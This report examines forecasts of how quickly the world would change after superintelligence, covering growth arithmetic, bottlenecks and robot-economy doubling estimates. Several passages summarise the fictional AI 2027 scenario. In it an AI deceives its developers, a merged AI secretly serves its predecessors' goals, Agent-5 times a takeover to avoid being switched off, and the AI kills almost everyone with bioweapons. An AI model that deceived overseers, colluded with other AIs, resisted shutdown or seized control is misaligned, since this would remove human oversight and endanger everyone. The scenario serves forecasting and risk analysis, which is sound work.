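# How fast the world would change after superintelligence, and how such forecasts are judged

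## What is being forecast, and how speed is measured

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means artificial intelligence much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The leading AI companies openly aim to build it. Forecasters who take that aim seriously disagree about how fast the physical world would change afterward. Some expect factories, cities and medicine to change beyond recognition within a year or two, some expect very fast change over a decade, and others expect change spread over several decades. These forecasts are separate from forecasts of when ASI will arrive, so someone who expects it in 2030 may still expect slow change afterward.

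Rob Wiblin described the range of views on economic growth when he interviewed the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice. Some people think AI will add about 0.3 percentage points to the yearly growth rate, while others think the economy will grow by 1,000% a year or more at its peak. The second figure is over three thousand times the first. Wiblin found it strange that people who had heard each other's reasons still did not change their views.

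Cotra did not dispute the range, and she traced it to two simple readings of history. Each camp uses a different reference class, meaning the set of past cases from which a forecaster estimates a new one. People who expect slow change look at the last 100 to 150 years, when the richest economies grew at about 2% a year and the arrival of electricity, television and computers caused no visible jump in growth. People who expect fast change look at the last ten thousand years, over which growth rose from perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC to 2%. *Hyperbolic growth*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, tracks how long world output took to double over this longer period. The doubling that ended in the year 1000 took about 1,000 years, the one ending in 1765 took 200, the one ending in 1900 took 40, and the one ending in 1975 took 15. Doubling times then stopped shortening, and recent doublings have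 taken 20 years or more.

Cotra admits that she leans towards the fast side. By her account, the slow camp distrusts estimates of ancient output, and the only acceleration both camps accept is the Industrial Revolution. The long-run argument therefore relies heavily on one well-documented acceleration, while the short-run argument relies on a century in which machines could not replace the people who ran them.

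### Terms, and when the clock starts

Some of the disagreement is over what artificial general intelligence (AGI) means. This report uses the term for AI that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost, which is close to the definition in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). Many people use it more loosely. Cotra recalls a conference panel where about seven of ten speakers expected AI able to do everything humans can do by 2030, and eight of ten expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the following decade. When she pressed them on the tension between these two expectations, they retreated to a weaker definition of AGI that today's products might already meet.

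A stricter definition of AGI can settle the argument about speed in advance. In *Taking AGI Literally*, the economist Cunningham (2026) also counts physical tasks, which the AI would perform through a robot. As he says, any remaining bottleneck (a slow, necessary step that limits the whole) then means AGI has not arrived yet. Someone who thinks robots will lag twenty years behind software can agree with all of his economics and still expect little change for twenty years after the first purely cognitive AGI.

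Two more terms describe feedback loops that might drive fast change. An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI ability because AI does the research that improves AI. An industrial explosion is rapid growth in physical production because machines build the machines used in production. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect the industrial explosion to start later and run more slowly, at least at first. Once a company has trained a powerful AI system, it can run millions of copies at once, but even with a perfected robot design, manufacturing millions of robots would take years.

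"After superintelligence" has at least three possible starting points: when ASI first exists inside a laboratory, when it is released to the public, and when AI controls enough physical machinery to make more chips and robots without human hands. Release might come months or years after the first ASI is built; Cotra points out that a company far enough ahead could keep its best system to itself and sell something weaker. She guesses that AI could control enough machinery within a year or a couple of years of beating every human expert at work done remotely by computer. Suppose a laboratory finishes an ASI in January 2030, releases it a year later, and machines run their own supply chain from January 2033. If the world is transformed by January 2035, the change has taken five, four or two years, depending on the starting point.

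Tom Davidson's forecasts for an earlier stage of AI development show how much the choice of measure can matter. In a report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), he forecast the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their 2020 economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he gave that interval about a 25% chance of lasting under a year and a 50% chance of lasting under three, assuming AGI comes by 2100. When he kept the same view of the technology but counted only AI research tasks at both ends of the interval, the chances fell to about 10% and 30%.

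### Five things that could change at different speeds

"The world" is also too broad a unit, because its parts could change at different speeds. Scientific knowledge could advance first, though unevenly, because mathematics needs little beyond thought and computing, while much of biology has to wait for experiments. Software and services come next. A company can copy a program to a million users in a day, but customers, courts and hospitals take longer to change how they work. The spread of a working technology into general use is called diffusion. Raising physical output, meaning the steel, electricity, robots and houses an economy makes in a year, requires building mines and factories.

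The built landscape changes even more slowly because it has accumulated over generations. Suppose a country adds 1% to its buildings in the first year and then doubles its annual construction every year. In year four, the country would still look mostly familiar despite a construction boom. By year six, annual construction would be 32 times what it was in the first year, but all the buildings added by then would equal only 63% of the original stock. New buildings would outnumber the old ones in year seven.

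The fifth measure, gross domestic product (GDP), is the one most forecasts use. It adds up what people pay for final goods and services. To get "real" growth, statisticians correct for price changes, which gives roughly the average growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by its share of spending. GDP can therefore mislead badly when prices collapse, because a good that becomes abundant and cheap can lose most of its weight. For example, if a product with a 5% share of spending doubles in quantity while everything else grows 2%, real GDP rises about 7%. If the product then becomes so cheap that its share drops to 1%, another doubling gives growth of only about 3%.

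Korinek and McKelvey's *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026) estimates that US spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, or just over 140% a year. Over the same period, the price of using AI of a given ability fell about 94% a year, so a dollar bought roughly 16 times as much as it had a year earlier. Together, these changes mean that the quantity of AI output delivered to users, adjusted for quality, grew about 39-fold a year. The paper's broader index, which also covers the training of new models, grew more than 2,000% a year. Hardly any of this growth shows up in GDP, partly because prices fell almost as fast as output rose, and partly because businesses buy much of the AI as an input, which national accounts subtract when calculating GDP.

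The large figure is also doubtful. Its quality adjustment relies on benchmark scores, and Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) rightly notes that extra speed and power may be worth little to users past a certain level. In Epoch AI's interview *Economics of AI*, the economist Philip Trammell goes further and doubts that any single number can capture growth in what people consume. He imagines a version of the Golden Horde, a successor state to Genghis Khan's empire, where horses are the only good. Any ordinary index would rise without limit as the horses multiplied, but no number of horses would give a rider the life of a middle-class American. GDP can therefore overstate a transformation as well as miss one.

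Binder partly avoids the problem by forecasting physical output without converting it into GDP. He reasons that military power and material abundance depend on how much gets built. But adding robots to steel still requires weighting them, and his data, the US government's tables of what each industry buys from the others, are in dollars.

### The arithmetic of doubling

Doubling time is the time a growing quantity takes to become twice as large. At a steady yearly growth rate g, it equals ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm and g is a decimal (0.035 for 3.5%).

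| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 |
| 3.5% | 20 years | 1.4 |
| 19% | 4 years | 5.7 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 |
| 1,000% | 3.5 months | 26 billion |

As the last row shows, growth of 1,000% a year would hit physical limits long before ten years were up, so people who mention that rate are talking about a peak. Growth with shorter doubling times would hit those limits even sooner. A quantity that doubles every five weeks doubles 10.4 times in a year, which multiplies it by about 1,350.

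Repeated doubling also weakens some seemingly decisive objections, such as slow diffusion. Cunningham imagines that the economy's potential output doubles every year, reaching 32 times its starting size after five years, while actual output closes only 3.5% of the gap between the two each year. By the fifth year, 3.5% of the gap is about as large as the entire original economy. However, the calculation assumes that potential output doubles every year, which a sceptic would deny.

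Delay does more damage when it sits inside the process. The standard tool here is Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl's work on parallel computing inspired in the 1960s:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of a job's original time that can go faster, and s is how many times faster that share goes. Suppose a factory's build time (from the decision to build until it works) is 20 months, six of which go on permits, curing concrete and other waits that nobody can shorten. If the other 14 months of work go ten times faster, the job takes 7.4 months, which is 2.7 times faster. If that work took no time at all, the job would still take six months. When 30% of a job's time cannot be shortened, the whole job can never go more than about 3.3 times faster. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner concedes a version of this in *From AGI to Superintelligence*,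 part of Situational Awareness, where he says that once 70% of a task is automated, the remaining 30% soon becomes the bottleneck.

The law limits how quickly one job finishes but not how many jobs can run at once, so a thousand factories started together would all open after the same six months. Binder relies on this when he argues that if humans must still do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people freed from the other 19 tasks could move to the remaining one. That works if they can learn the task. But extra workers don't make concrete set faster, and where each generation of factories has to make the equipment for the next, the wait repeats with every doubling. Much of the dispute about speed is over how much of the work can't be sped up, and whether an ASI could redesign the work to avoid that part.

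### From "takeoff" to four positions

The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion and be "the last invention that man need ever make". In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence a takeoff, which could be slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) or fast (minutes, hours or days). In 2018, Christiano defined takeoff speed by economic growth instead. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he considers takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would therefore mean growth of about 19% a year on the way to 100%. The forecaster Kokotajlo searched history for sudden doublings that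 had no earlier doubling over a period four times as long. He considered the 300 years after 1300 but ruled them out on a technicality, because output had already doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that AI could improve steadily for years while remaining too small a part of the economy to register, so a test based on output would count smooth technical progress as a fast takeoff. A reply there, evidently from Christiano, considers a simple case in which AI substitutes perfectly for people and its output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of total output comes when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. In the four years before that, AI has grown from almost nothing to equal human output, which already doubles the total, so takeoff counts as slow. If AI output grows faster, takeoff can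 count as fast. The same reply raised the chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%, with most of that probability close to the boundary between slow and fast.

Current forecasts of what follows superintelligence fall into four broad positions, which often measure different things and start from different dates. Binder, for instance, assumes no superintelligence in his yearly-doubling estimate. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* presents the fast decade as a research estimate of 100 years of technological progress in under ten.

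| Position | What its holders expect | Mainly counted | Typical starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| One to two years | A transformed physical world almost at once | Physical output, built landscape | ASI exists |
| Yearly doubling | Output doubles about every year, after a build-up of several years | Physical output | AGI can run robots |
| Fast decade | About a century of progress in ten years or less | Science and technology | AI can do researchers' work |
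| Several decades | Gradual change at the pace of diffusion | GDP, everyday use | AI is on general release |

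## The view that the world is transformed within a year or two

Ajeya Cotra imagines a vast population of superhuman AI agents inventing technology far faster than people could, including more powerful successors to themselves. She thinks that a year or two into that process, they will probably have developed something like spacecraft that travel close to the speed of light, or molecular nanotechnology, which would build objects by placing individual molecules. Denain and Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, quote her forecast as an example of a claim they often encounter, and argue that half of the case for it is missing.

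This forecast gives no calendar date, because its period starts once the agents are already superhuman and numerous. It is also about what they could invent, not how much of the world they would change, so one working probe would fulfil it even if nearly every street on Earth looked the same as before.

Cotra's other forecasts show how quickly she thinks AI could go from surpassing experts to running its own industry. In January 2026 she wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that AI had a 5% chance of outdoing the leading human expert in every field by the end of the year, and a 2.5% chance of becoming self-sufficient by then. Self-sufficient AI could keep repairing its machines and increasing its numbers if every human died. She expects AI to reach about the expert-beating level before it becomes self-sufficient, at least on the main route, so her figures imply that if such AI had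 arrived during 2026, it would have had roughly an even chance of running its own industry by December. These are rough guesses about unlikely events, so the ratio shouldn't carry much weight. But later that year she wrote in the newsletter that once AI no longer needs people for AI research, taking over chip and power production would mainly require spreading AI widely and building enough machines for it to operate.

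Some people expect even faster change. In another post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes a "classic" view of fast takeoff, without saying that she holds it. She supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the world's scientists and engineers. On the fast view, AI then spends some months improving itself while physical technology hardly changes. After that, it needs only months, weeks or days to create technologies that would have taken people centuries. She also describes a slower view, on which AI can't improve itself explosively until machines also run the factories that supply it. Even on this view, the world becomes unrecognisable within years.

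Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, come closest to the fast view. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra puts their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at the far end of the range. She says they expect researchers to discover, rather suddenly and unpredictably, an AI so intelligent that people are like cats, mice or ants beside it. This AI would then have extreme effects on the physical world almost immediately, with nanotechnology as the standard example. Their forecast depends on that sudden jump in intelligence. Cotra's own best guess is that weaker AI will already have changed the world a good deal before any system beats every expert.

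### The racing ending of *AI 2027*

The most detailed scenario of this period is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published in 2025. It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain and has two endings. In the racing ending, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using a model that some of the company's safety researchers suspect of working against them.

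"AI 2027" describes a scenario in which OpenBrain, a fictional AI company, is running 400,000 copies of Agent-5, the successor to Agent-4, by November 2027. By the end of the year, the company has an artificial superintelligence. Senior politicians and military leaders get access first. The public gets access around the middle of 2028, by which time Agent-5 controls almost all of OpenBrain's computing power and the authorities nearly always take its advice. New medicines arrive every week, though they still need regulatory approval.

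The American and Chinese AIs each persuade their own military that the other country is building terrifying weapons. Both governments respond by setting up special economic zones, where they waive most regulations and let AI plan production. People do much of the building at first. High pay draws in workers who have lost their jobs, and Agent-5 directs every detail of their work through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Some of the new factories make consumer goods or weapons, but most of the new capacity is used to expand production further. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month.

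In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their AIs with a shared one, which secretly serves the goals of the AIs it replaces. The zones become overcrowded, and new ones open around the world. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled all of them, along with large parts of the ocean. For about three months it spreads factories and solar panels over prairies and ice caps, and in mid-2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. This happens two and a half years after the first ASI and about two years after its release. Most new construction stays inside the zones for the first year after the release.

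Kokotajlo and his co-authors offer this as one concrete possibility among many. They call their task impossible and compare predicting what AI will do once it outthinks people to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. When they published, they considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates ranged from 2028 to 2035, and they have since revised their forecasts.

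### What "1.5 orders of magnitude" means

In a note to the scenario, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues put the acceleration of economic growth in their story at about 1.5 orders of magnitude over a few years. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 1.5 of them make a factor of 10^1.5, or about 32. They start from an economy that doubles every 20 years:

20 years ÷ 10^1.5 = 20 ÷ 31.6 ≈ 0.63 years ≈ 7.6 months

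An economy that doubles every 7.6 months triples in a year. This fits the story's account of 2028, in which the zones would double in about a year if they had to supply themselves. They grow faster because they can buy what they need from the human economy or dismantle its equipment. These inputs matter less as the zones outgrow the human economy.

A doubling time of 7.6 months fits the end of the story less well. Between the end of 2028 and early 2030, it would multiply output by less than four, raising production from 12 million robots a year to a little over 40 million, far too few to fill large parts of the ocean. For the last year to happen as described, growth has to accelerate by well over 1.5 orders of magnitude, or what spreads has to be much smaller and faster than a robot.

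The yearly doubling rests partly on a comparison with Tesla's factory in Shanghai, which makes about 750,000 cars a year. At around two tons each, the cars weigh 1.5 million tons. Kokotajlo and his co-authors estimate the factory's weight from that of the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.8 million square feet. The factory has 4.5 million square feet, so it should weigh at most 600,000 tons, and it produces its own weight in cars in about five months.

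That comparison overstates what the factory produces, because much of a car's weight arrives as steel, glass and finished parts. A fair count would include the mines, steelworks, chip plants and power stations needed to make them. Cars also can't build car factories. Estimates of how soon a robot pays back its own cost are a better guide to how fast an economy of machines could double.

### A century of thought in half a year

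The general case for change within a year or two has four premises: ASI will run as a huge number of very fast copies, thought can replace most trial and error, new technology can bypass existing industry, and nobody will stop this. Forecasters rely on these premises to different degrees. *AI 2027* begins with car factories and human builders, so its forecast for 2028 depends more on government cooperation than on exotic technology. Forecasters who expect nanotechnology within months can assume much less cooperation, but they have to assume that an ASI can build something that works and that no engineer has ever built.

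The premise about copies and speed is the easiest to accept. Kokotajlo and colleagues suppose that Agent-5 reads, writes and thinks on average 200 times as fast as a person, so it does 100 years of thinking in half a year. If all 400,000 copies ran at that speed, they would do 40 million years of thinking in that time. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine institutions rising and falling inside the data centre and one scientific revolution following another. Denain and Ho are sceptical about much else, but they consider it plausible that AI that automates AI research would soon far surpass human experts.

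Getting from years of thinking to years of progress is harder. An AI that thinks 200 times as fast as a person also waits 200 times as long, by its own clock, for anything that happens at normal speed. If cells need a week to grow in a dish, the AI waits nearly four of its years for the result. It can run thousands of dishes at once and plan for every outcome while it waits. But if each experiment depends on the result of the last, the AI has to run them in sequence, and each one takes another week.

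Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that can't be sped up limits how fast the whole job can be done. Suppose that a hundred years of technological progress consist of 90% thinking and 10% waiting for physical events. Even if the thinking took no time, that progress would still take ten years. If waiting made up only 1%, and thinking went 200 times faster, it would take about 18 months. So if waiting does make up 10%, anyone who expects a century of progress in a year or two has to believe that an ASI could cut that waiting to about a tenth, whether by learning more from each experiment, running experiments side by side, or doing without them.

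AI that thinks fast can also run out of things to discover, a point Kokotajlo and his co-authors make about AI research. If ordinary researchers would reach the limits of some line of work in five to ten years, AI that makes progress 100 times as fast would reach them in 18 to 37 days, and progress would then stop.

### How far thought can replace experiment

Theory has sometimes come long before practice. Denain and Ho cite Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who derived an equation for the motion of rockets in 1903 and used it to show that liquid fuels, unlike gunpowder, could carry a rocket into space. The first rocket reached space 41 years later. The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke described a network of three communications satellites about 19 years early. Denain and Ho admit that they picked successes and that a list of failures might be less encouraging.

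Both sides can use these examples. Tsiolkovsky ruled out gunpowder without experiments, and an ASI could rule out bad designs in every field at once. But knowing how to keep a nozzle from melting takes more than an equation of motion, and engineers spent much of those 41 years learning such things by building engines. Cotra's side can answer that the engineers were also short of money, staff and computers, so the delay is weak evidence of how long the tests themselves had to take.

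Chemistry and biology pose a further problem, because the computing needed for exact calculation grows very quickly with the number of atoms. Density functional theory, the standard method for calculating the behaviour of molecules and materials, typically needs about eight times as much computing when the number of atoms doubles. Its basic forms also leave out the weak attractions between molecules, which matter a great deal when molecules have to fit together. Corrections exist, and an ASI would surely find better ones, but somebody would have to check them against real molecules.

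AI can also learn shortcuts that avoid the full calculation. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, often gives in minutes an answer that used to take a laboratory months or years. It learned from about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out by experiment over half a century. An ASI could probably get much more out of existing data. Where there is no data, as with machines unlike anything in nature, it would have to start by making measurements.

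In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about whether AI would be held back by knowledge that was never written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and manuals behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan each know which settings keep a particular machine running. Cotra expects companies to train AI on that knowledge beforehand, since automating such work would be profitable. She also expects later systems to learn new tasks quickly by reading what exists, doing the job badly at first and improving.

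Her reply answers Lee's example well, but it partly gives up the idea that thought can do without trial and error, because the trials are still needed, even if they are shorter. Whether the forecast is one year or ten depends on how much shorter they are. In the same debate, she says only that self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, including the time needed to develop it. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty.

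Denain and Ho want people to estimate the speed of change one technology at a time. A researcher would choose a specific goal, such as a probe that can copy itself in another solar system, state how many AI workers there are and how fast they think, and then work out how long development would take. They know of only one public attempt with explicit assumptions about AI, Damon Binder's design for a solar power system that robots could build. They also respond to the objection that nobody can model a mind far beyond their own. They argue that if a billion AIs that only matched the best human experts could develop nanotechnology in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. Without such estimates, there is little support for confidently predicting or ruling out a transformation within two years.

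### Going around existing industry

If ASI had to expand through today's mines, ports and factories, their speed would limit how fast it could grow. Molecular nanotechnology appeals to people who expect change within months because it might not need that infrastructure. The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea in the 1980s. Ordinary manufacturing cuts, melts and presses material in bulk, whereas Drexler proposed tiny machines that would hold chosen molecules together so that they bond exactly where the design requires.

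Living cells already do something similar. A ribosome builds a protein by joining amino acids in the order that a genetic message specifies, and the chain then folds into a working part. Yudkowsky and Soares include artificial ribosomes in their book's story. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, an online supplement to the book, they count these as an example of molecular nanotechnology and point out that researchers are already trying to make synthetic ribosomes. They present the technologies in the story as their best guesses about what is close to the limits of physics.

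To change the world as these forecasts describe, such machines would have to do much more than a ribosome does. They would need to find raw materials and energy outside a laboratory, copy themselves, follow instructions about what else to make, and join their products into objects large and strong enough to be useful. They would also need great accuracy. A ribosome puts in the wrong amino acid roughly once in 10,000 times, so about 97% of chains that are 300 units long come out perfect. At the same rate, a machine with a million parts would contain about a hundred mistakes. Its designer would need ways to correct or tolerate errors, as living things do.

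If all of this worked, the growth would take very little time. A machine that weighed as much as a bacterium, about a trillionth of a gram, would have to double 60 times before the copies weighed a tonne in total. At one doubling an hour, that takes two and a half days, as long as materials and energy hold out. Nearly all of Cotra's year or two is therefore time for inventing the first machine that works, which is the stage that Denain and Ho say people rarely try to estimate.

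Cotra can imagine an ASI in a data centre directing people and robots through laboratory experiments until they produce small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She finds it hard to argue that the chance of this is very low. Lee doesn't rule it out, but he thinks it might take a new kind of technology that needs decades to develop. He points out that aeroplanes outdo birds in some ways, but engineers are nowhere near building an artificial bird that is as efficient as a real one and can land on a branch. The comparison also partly supports Cotra's view, because people learned to fly without building an artificial bird. Similarly, an ASI would need only a machine that copies itself and does useful work, and that machine could be unlike any organism.

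### What living things show about speed

Organisms are the only things known to build complete copies of themselves from raw materials, and many do it quickly. The table compares them with an economy that doubles every 20 years, using typical figures for populations with plenty of food.

| What grows | Doubling time | Speed compared with a 20-year doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Robot economy in *AI 2027* | 7.6 months | 32 times |
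| Rats | about 6 weeks | 170 times |
| Fruit flies | about 3 days | 2,400 times |
| Ocean algae imagined in *AI 2027* | 12 hours | 15,000 times |
| Bacteria | about 2 hours | 88,000 times |

Kokotajlo and his co-authors treat the speed at which living things reproduce as a lower bound on the speed machines could eventually reach. An organism must carry everything it needs in one body, while an economy can divide the work among specialised machines that ship parts to one another. Designers can also use materials that no animal can grow. Rats can reproduce in six weeks, so machines might take less time.

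The same figures can serve as an upper bound on how fast an economy could grow. Natural selection has favoured fast reproduction for billions of years, and a bacterium makes little except more bacteria, usually in water that already contains its food. An economy also has to make turbines, chips and rockets, which take many more steps and often need great heat or extreme purity. On this reading, an economy of machines is unlikely to grow nearly as fast as a population of rats.

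Energy requirements support the second reading for anything heavy. If a machine runs on sunlight, and making each kilogram of it takes 17 megajoules, about as much energy as a kilogram of dry plant matter contains, then its doubling time depends on how much it weighs per square metre and how much of the light it captures. A square metre of sunny ground receives roughly 17 megajoules a day. A film of algae that weighs 25 grams per square metre and captures 5% of the light can double in 12 hours, while machinery that weighs 100 kilograms per square metre and captures 20% needs 500 days. The machinery could double sooner with nuclear power or fuel, but somebody would have to build the power stations or dig up the fuel. Small organisms double so fast partly because they have much less mass to build than a factory does.

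Kokotajlo and his co-authors suggest in reply that the robot economy might eventually turn into something like a new kind of algae, which nothing can digest and which doubles twice a day until it covers the oceans within two months. Other artificial species would eat the algae and turn them into more useful products, which floating factories would turn into large objects such as rockets. The arithmetic for covering the oceans is sound, since algae starting from one square metre would need 48 doublings, or 24 days at two a day. Real algae never get that far because they run out of nutrients and other creatures eat them.

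The later steps are much weaker. Companies already use engineered microbes to make insulin, so a fast-growing organism can produce something valuable that it doesn't need itself. But nobody has shown a chain of organisms that ends in a rocket or a computer chip, and each link would add time. The biological cases prove that physical things can double very fast, but on their own they are weak evidence about AI, as Denain and Ho say of fruit flies.

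### Whether anyone would stop it

Governments, courts and voters could slow this down, but Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* why the team doubts they would. To automate the economy, an ASI would need money, government support and factories. Investors would hurry to supply the money. Factories would be affordable, since in 2025 OpenAI was worth more than all the American carmakers except Tesla combined. Governments would help because a rival would be close behind. Alexander says that if full automation gave growth of 50% a year and half-hearted automation gave 25%, waiting more than about a year would be slow national suicide.

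His numbers support a milder conclusion. If two economies start at the same size and grow at 50% and 25% a year, the faster one will be 20% larger after one year and 2.5 times as large after five. A government could probably survive a year or two of hesitation, unless its rival turned the early gains into a decisive weapon. But a delay that long could be enough to make a forecast of transformation within a year or two wrong.

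Alexander is sceptical of very fast automation, although he grants that his colleagues have studied it more closely. His best precedent is America's conversion to war production, which took about three years, but in the scenario superintelligence does the equivalent in one.

The scenario also makes demanding political assumptions. Most of the American public wants to negotiate a pause with China, but the president refuses. Agent-5 is extremely persuasive, yet *AI 2027* states that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 had only the political skill of an ordinary corporate lobbyist. Ordinary lobbyists rarely get governments to suspend most of their regulations within months, even in a limited area, so the scenario has to rely mainly on the fear of losing an arms race to explain why governments do so.

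An ASI with its own goals might also choose to go slowly. In the scenario, Agent-5 could perhaps seize power openly by the end of 2027, but people could still switch it off if the attempt failed. It waits because it could lose everything in a failed coup, and starting to settle space a few years later would set it back very little.

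## The calculation that an automated economy could double every year

The case for yearly doubling requires no new inventions except AI that can replace human workers, including manual workers, whereas forecasts of change within a year or two depend on what a superintelligence could invent. Its supporters argue that today's kinds of machines could build copies of themselves, and of the mines, power stations and factories they depend on, in about a year.

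A country that doubled its factories next year would have nobody to run the new ones, because investment cannot quickly produce more workers. Building much faster than the workforce grows therefore brings little benefit. Binder estimates that people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces buildings and machines as they wear out. If factories could make robots to do the work, their owners could put nearly all the output into more factories and robots, and each round of building would make the next one larger.

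### Directed workers first, then robots

Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. It monitors them through phones or other sensors, advises each one in real time, and reorganises whole factories and industries. This stage needs no robots, so it could begin soon after AI can do the thinking. In the second stage, robots and other machines take over all physical work, including making more machines. A whole chain of factories makes the new machines, so no single robot has to copy itself. In the third stage, nanotechnology, the machines become much smaller and faster to copy.

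Davidson and Hadshar guess that the first stage could bring a one-time increase of about tenfold in physical output. The best manual workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, so directing workers well might double output per worker. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, so better organisation might triple it. Office workers who lose their jobs to AI could double the number of manual workers. Multiplying these factors gives 12, which they round down to 10.

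That figure looks high. A firm is productive partly because its workers are, so the first two factors overlap. The calculation also assumes that the extra workers will have enough machines, steel and electricity. Making ten times as many cars takes roughly ten times as much steel, and a steelworks that already runs day and night can't increase its output tenfold, however well AI directs the staff. The gain could be large on building sites that stand empty at night and much smaller in power generation.

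### Two rough estimates of the first doubling

For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar ask how long the stock of robots would take to double. They assume today's physical technology and plenty of AI as good as the best human experts, but no better.

Their first estimate compares what American factories produce with what the factories are worth. It uses value added, which is the value of an industry's output minus what it buys from other industries. In 2022, US manufacturing had a value added of $2.6 trillion and owned $5.4 trillion of physical capital, meaning buildings and equipment:

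$5.4 trillion ÷ $2.6 trillion a year ≈ 2.1 years

Davidson and Hadshar write "billions" but must mean "trillions". Opportimes (2026) gives the Commerce Department's figure for that year as $2,650 billion, and FRED's *Real Value Added by Industry* (2026), from a Federal Reserve database, gives $2,281 billion in 2017 prices. The error doesn't affect the ratio. Davidson and Hadshar's summary table also shows the fraction upside down, but they calculate it correctly in the text.

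They then adjust the two-year estimate. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which slows the doubling. The estimate also ignores the cost of labour, but they expect this to matter less than the gain from running factories day and night. Superhumanly good management might make the process two to four times faster. With these adjustments, they estimate a doubling time of roughly a year or less.

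Simple division also leaves out compounding, as though none of the factories' output were used until the two years were up. If each new factory started producing as soon as it was ready, the doubling time would fall from 2.1 years to about 17 months, before any allowance for wear. But the mines, railways and power stations that factories need must double too, and power stations require a lot of capital relative to their output.

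The second estimate is of how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock would do three times as much work, and one that was also as good as a highly productive worker would do double that, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months.

This time, the corrections slow the doubling. The price of a robot includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If the factory had to pay for itself within one year, that part of the price would be ten times higher. A five-month doubling would also require building new factories within weeks, and building in a hurry costs more. Davidson and Hadshar think these problems raise the estimate to between one and two years. Cheap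 AI labour might then halve the cost of making robots, which would bring the estimate back to about a year or less.

The agreement between the two methods is not strong evidence, because the authors chose the adjustments by judgement and some of them are as large as the resulting estimate. They call their work a rough research note and give this second method less weight. In the main text they expect a doubling time of around a year, but the appendix concludes with "a few years". For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

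### How experience could shorten later doublings

Companies usually get better at making a product as they make more of it. An experience curve shows how far the cost falls each time total production doubles. If the cost of making a robot halves, the same effort produces twice as many robots, so the growth rate of the robot population doubles.

Davidson and Hadshar found no reliable estimate of how quickly robots get cheaper as production grows, so they collected estimates for other products. Production of computer hardware and similar goods has to double between 1 and 2.5 times for the cost to halve. Energy technologies need 2 to 10 doublings, and the economy as a whole needs about 3. Computer chips are an exception, needing only a fifth of a doubling. Davidson and Hadshar guess that the stock of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled.

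The table shows what this range implies if the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time then falls in steps.

| Doublings of the stock before the doubling time halves | Time until a doubling takes less than a week | Growth of the stock by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 years | 64 times |
| 3 | 5.9 years | 260,000 times |
| 5 | 9.8 years | 1 billion times |

The last row is close to a physical limit. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that people have made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, and that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power about 100 trillion of them at 100 watts each. A billionfold increase in the number of robots would use all of that energy just as the doubling time dropped below a week.

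Past cost curves may not hold at such speeds. When a product's output takes years to double, engineers also have years to study problems and try new designs, so the data can't easily separate the effect of experience from the effect of time. If some of the savings came from having more time, costs would fall less with each doubling once doublings took only weeks. Factories, mines and power lines would also have to get cheaper along with the robots, or they would hold back growth. Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill nevertheless discuss the case for weekly doublings in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* (2026).

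In the online discussion of Davidson and Hadshar, one reader argued that a superintelligence would learn more from each robot, so its costs should fall along a steeper curve. Another participant replied that learning ten times as much per robot gives only a one-time gain. If people would reach a given doubling time after building 100 billion robots, a superintelligence would reach it after 10 billion, and later doublings would follow the same curve as before. With experience curves like these, that saves a little over three doublings.

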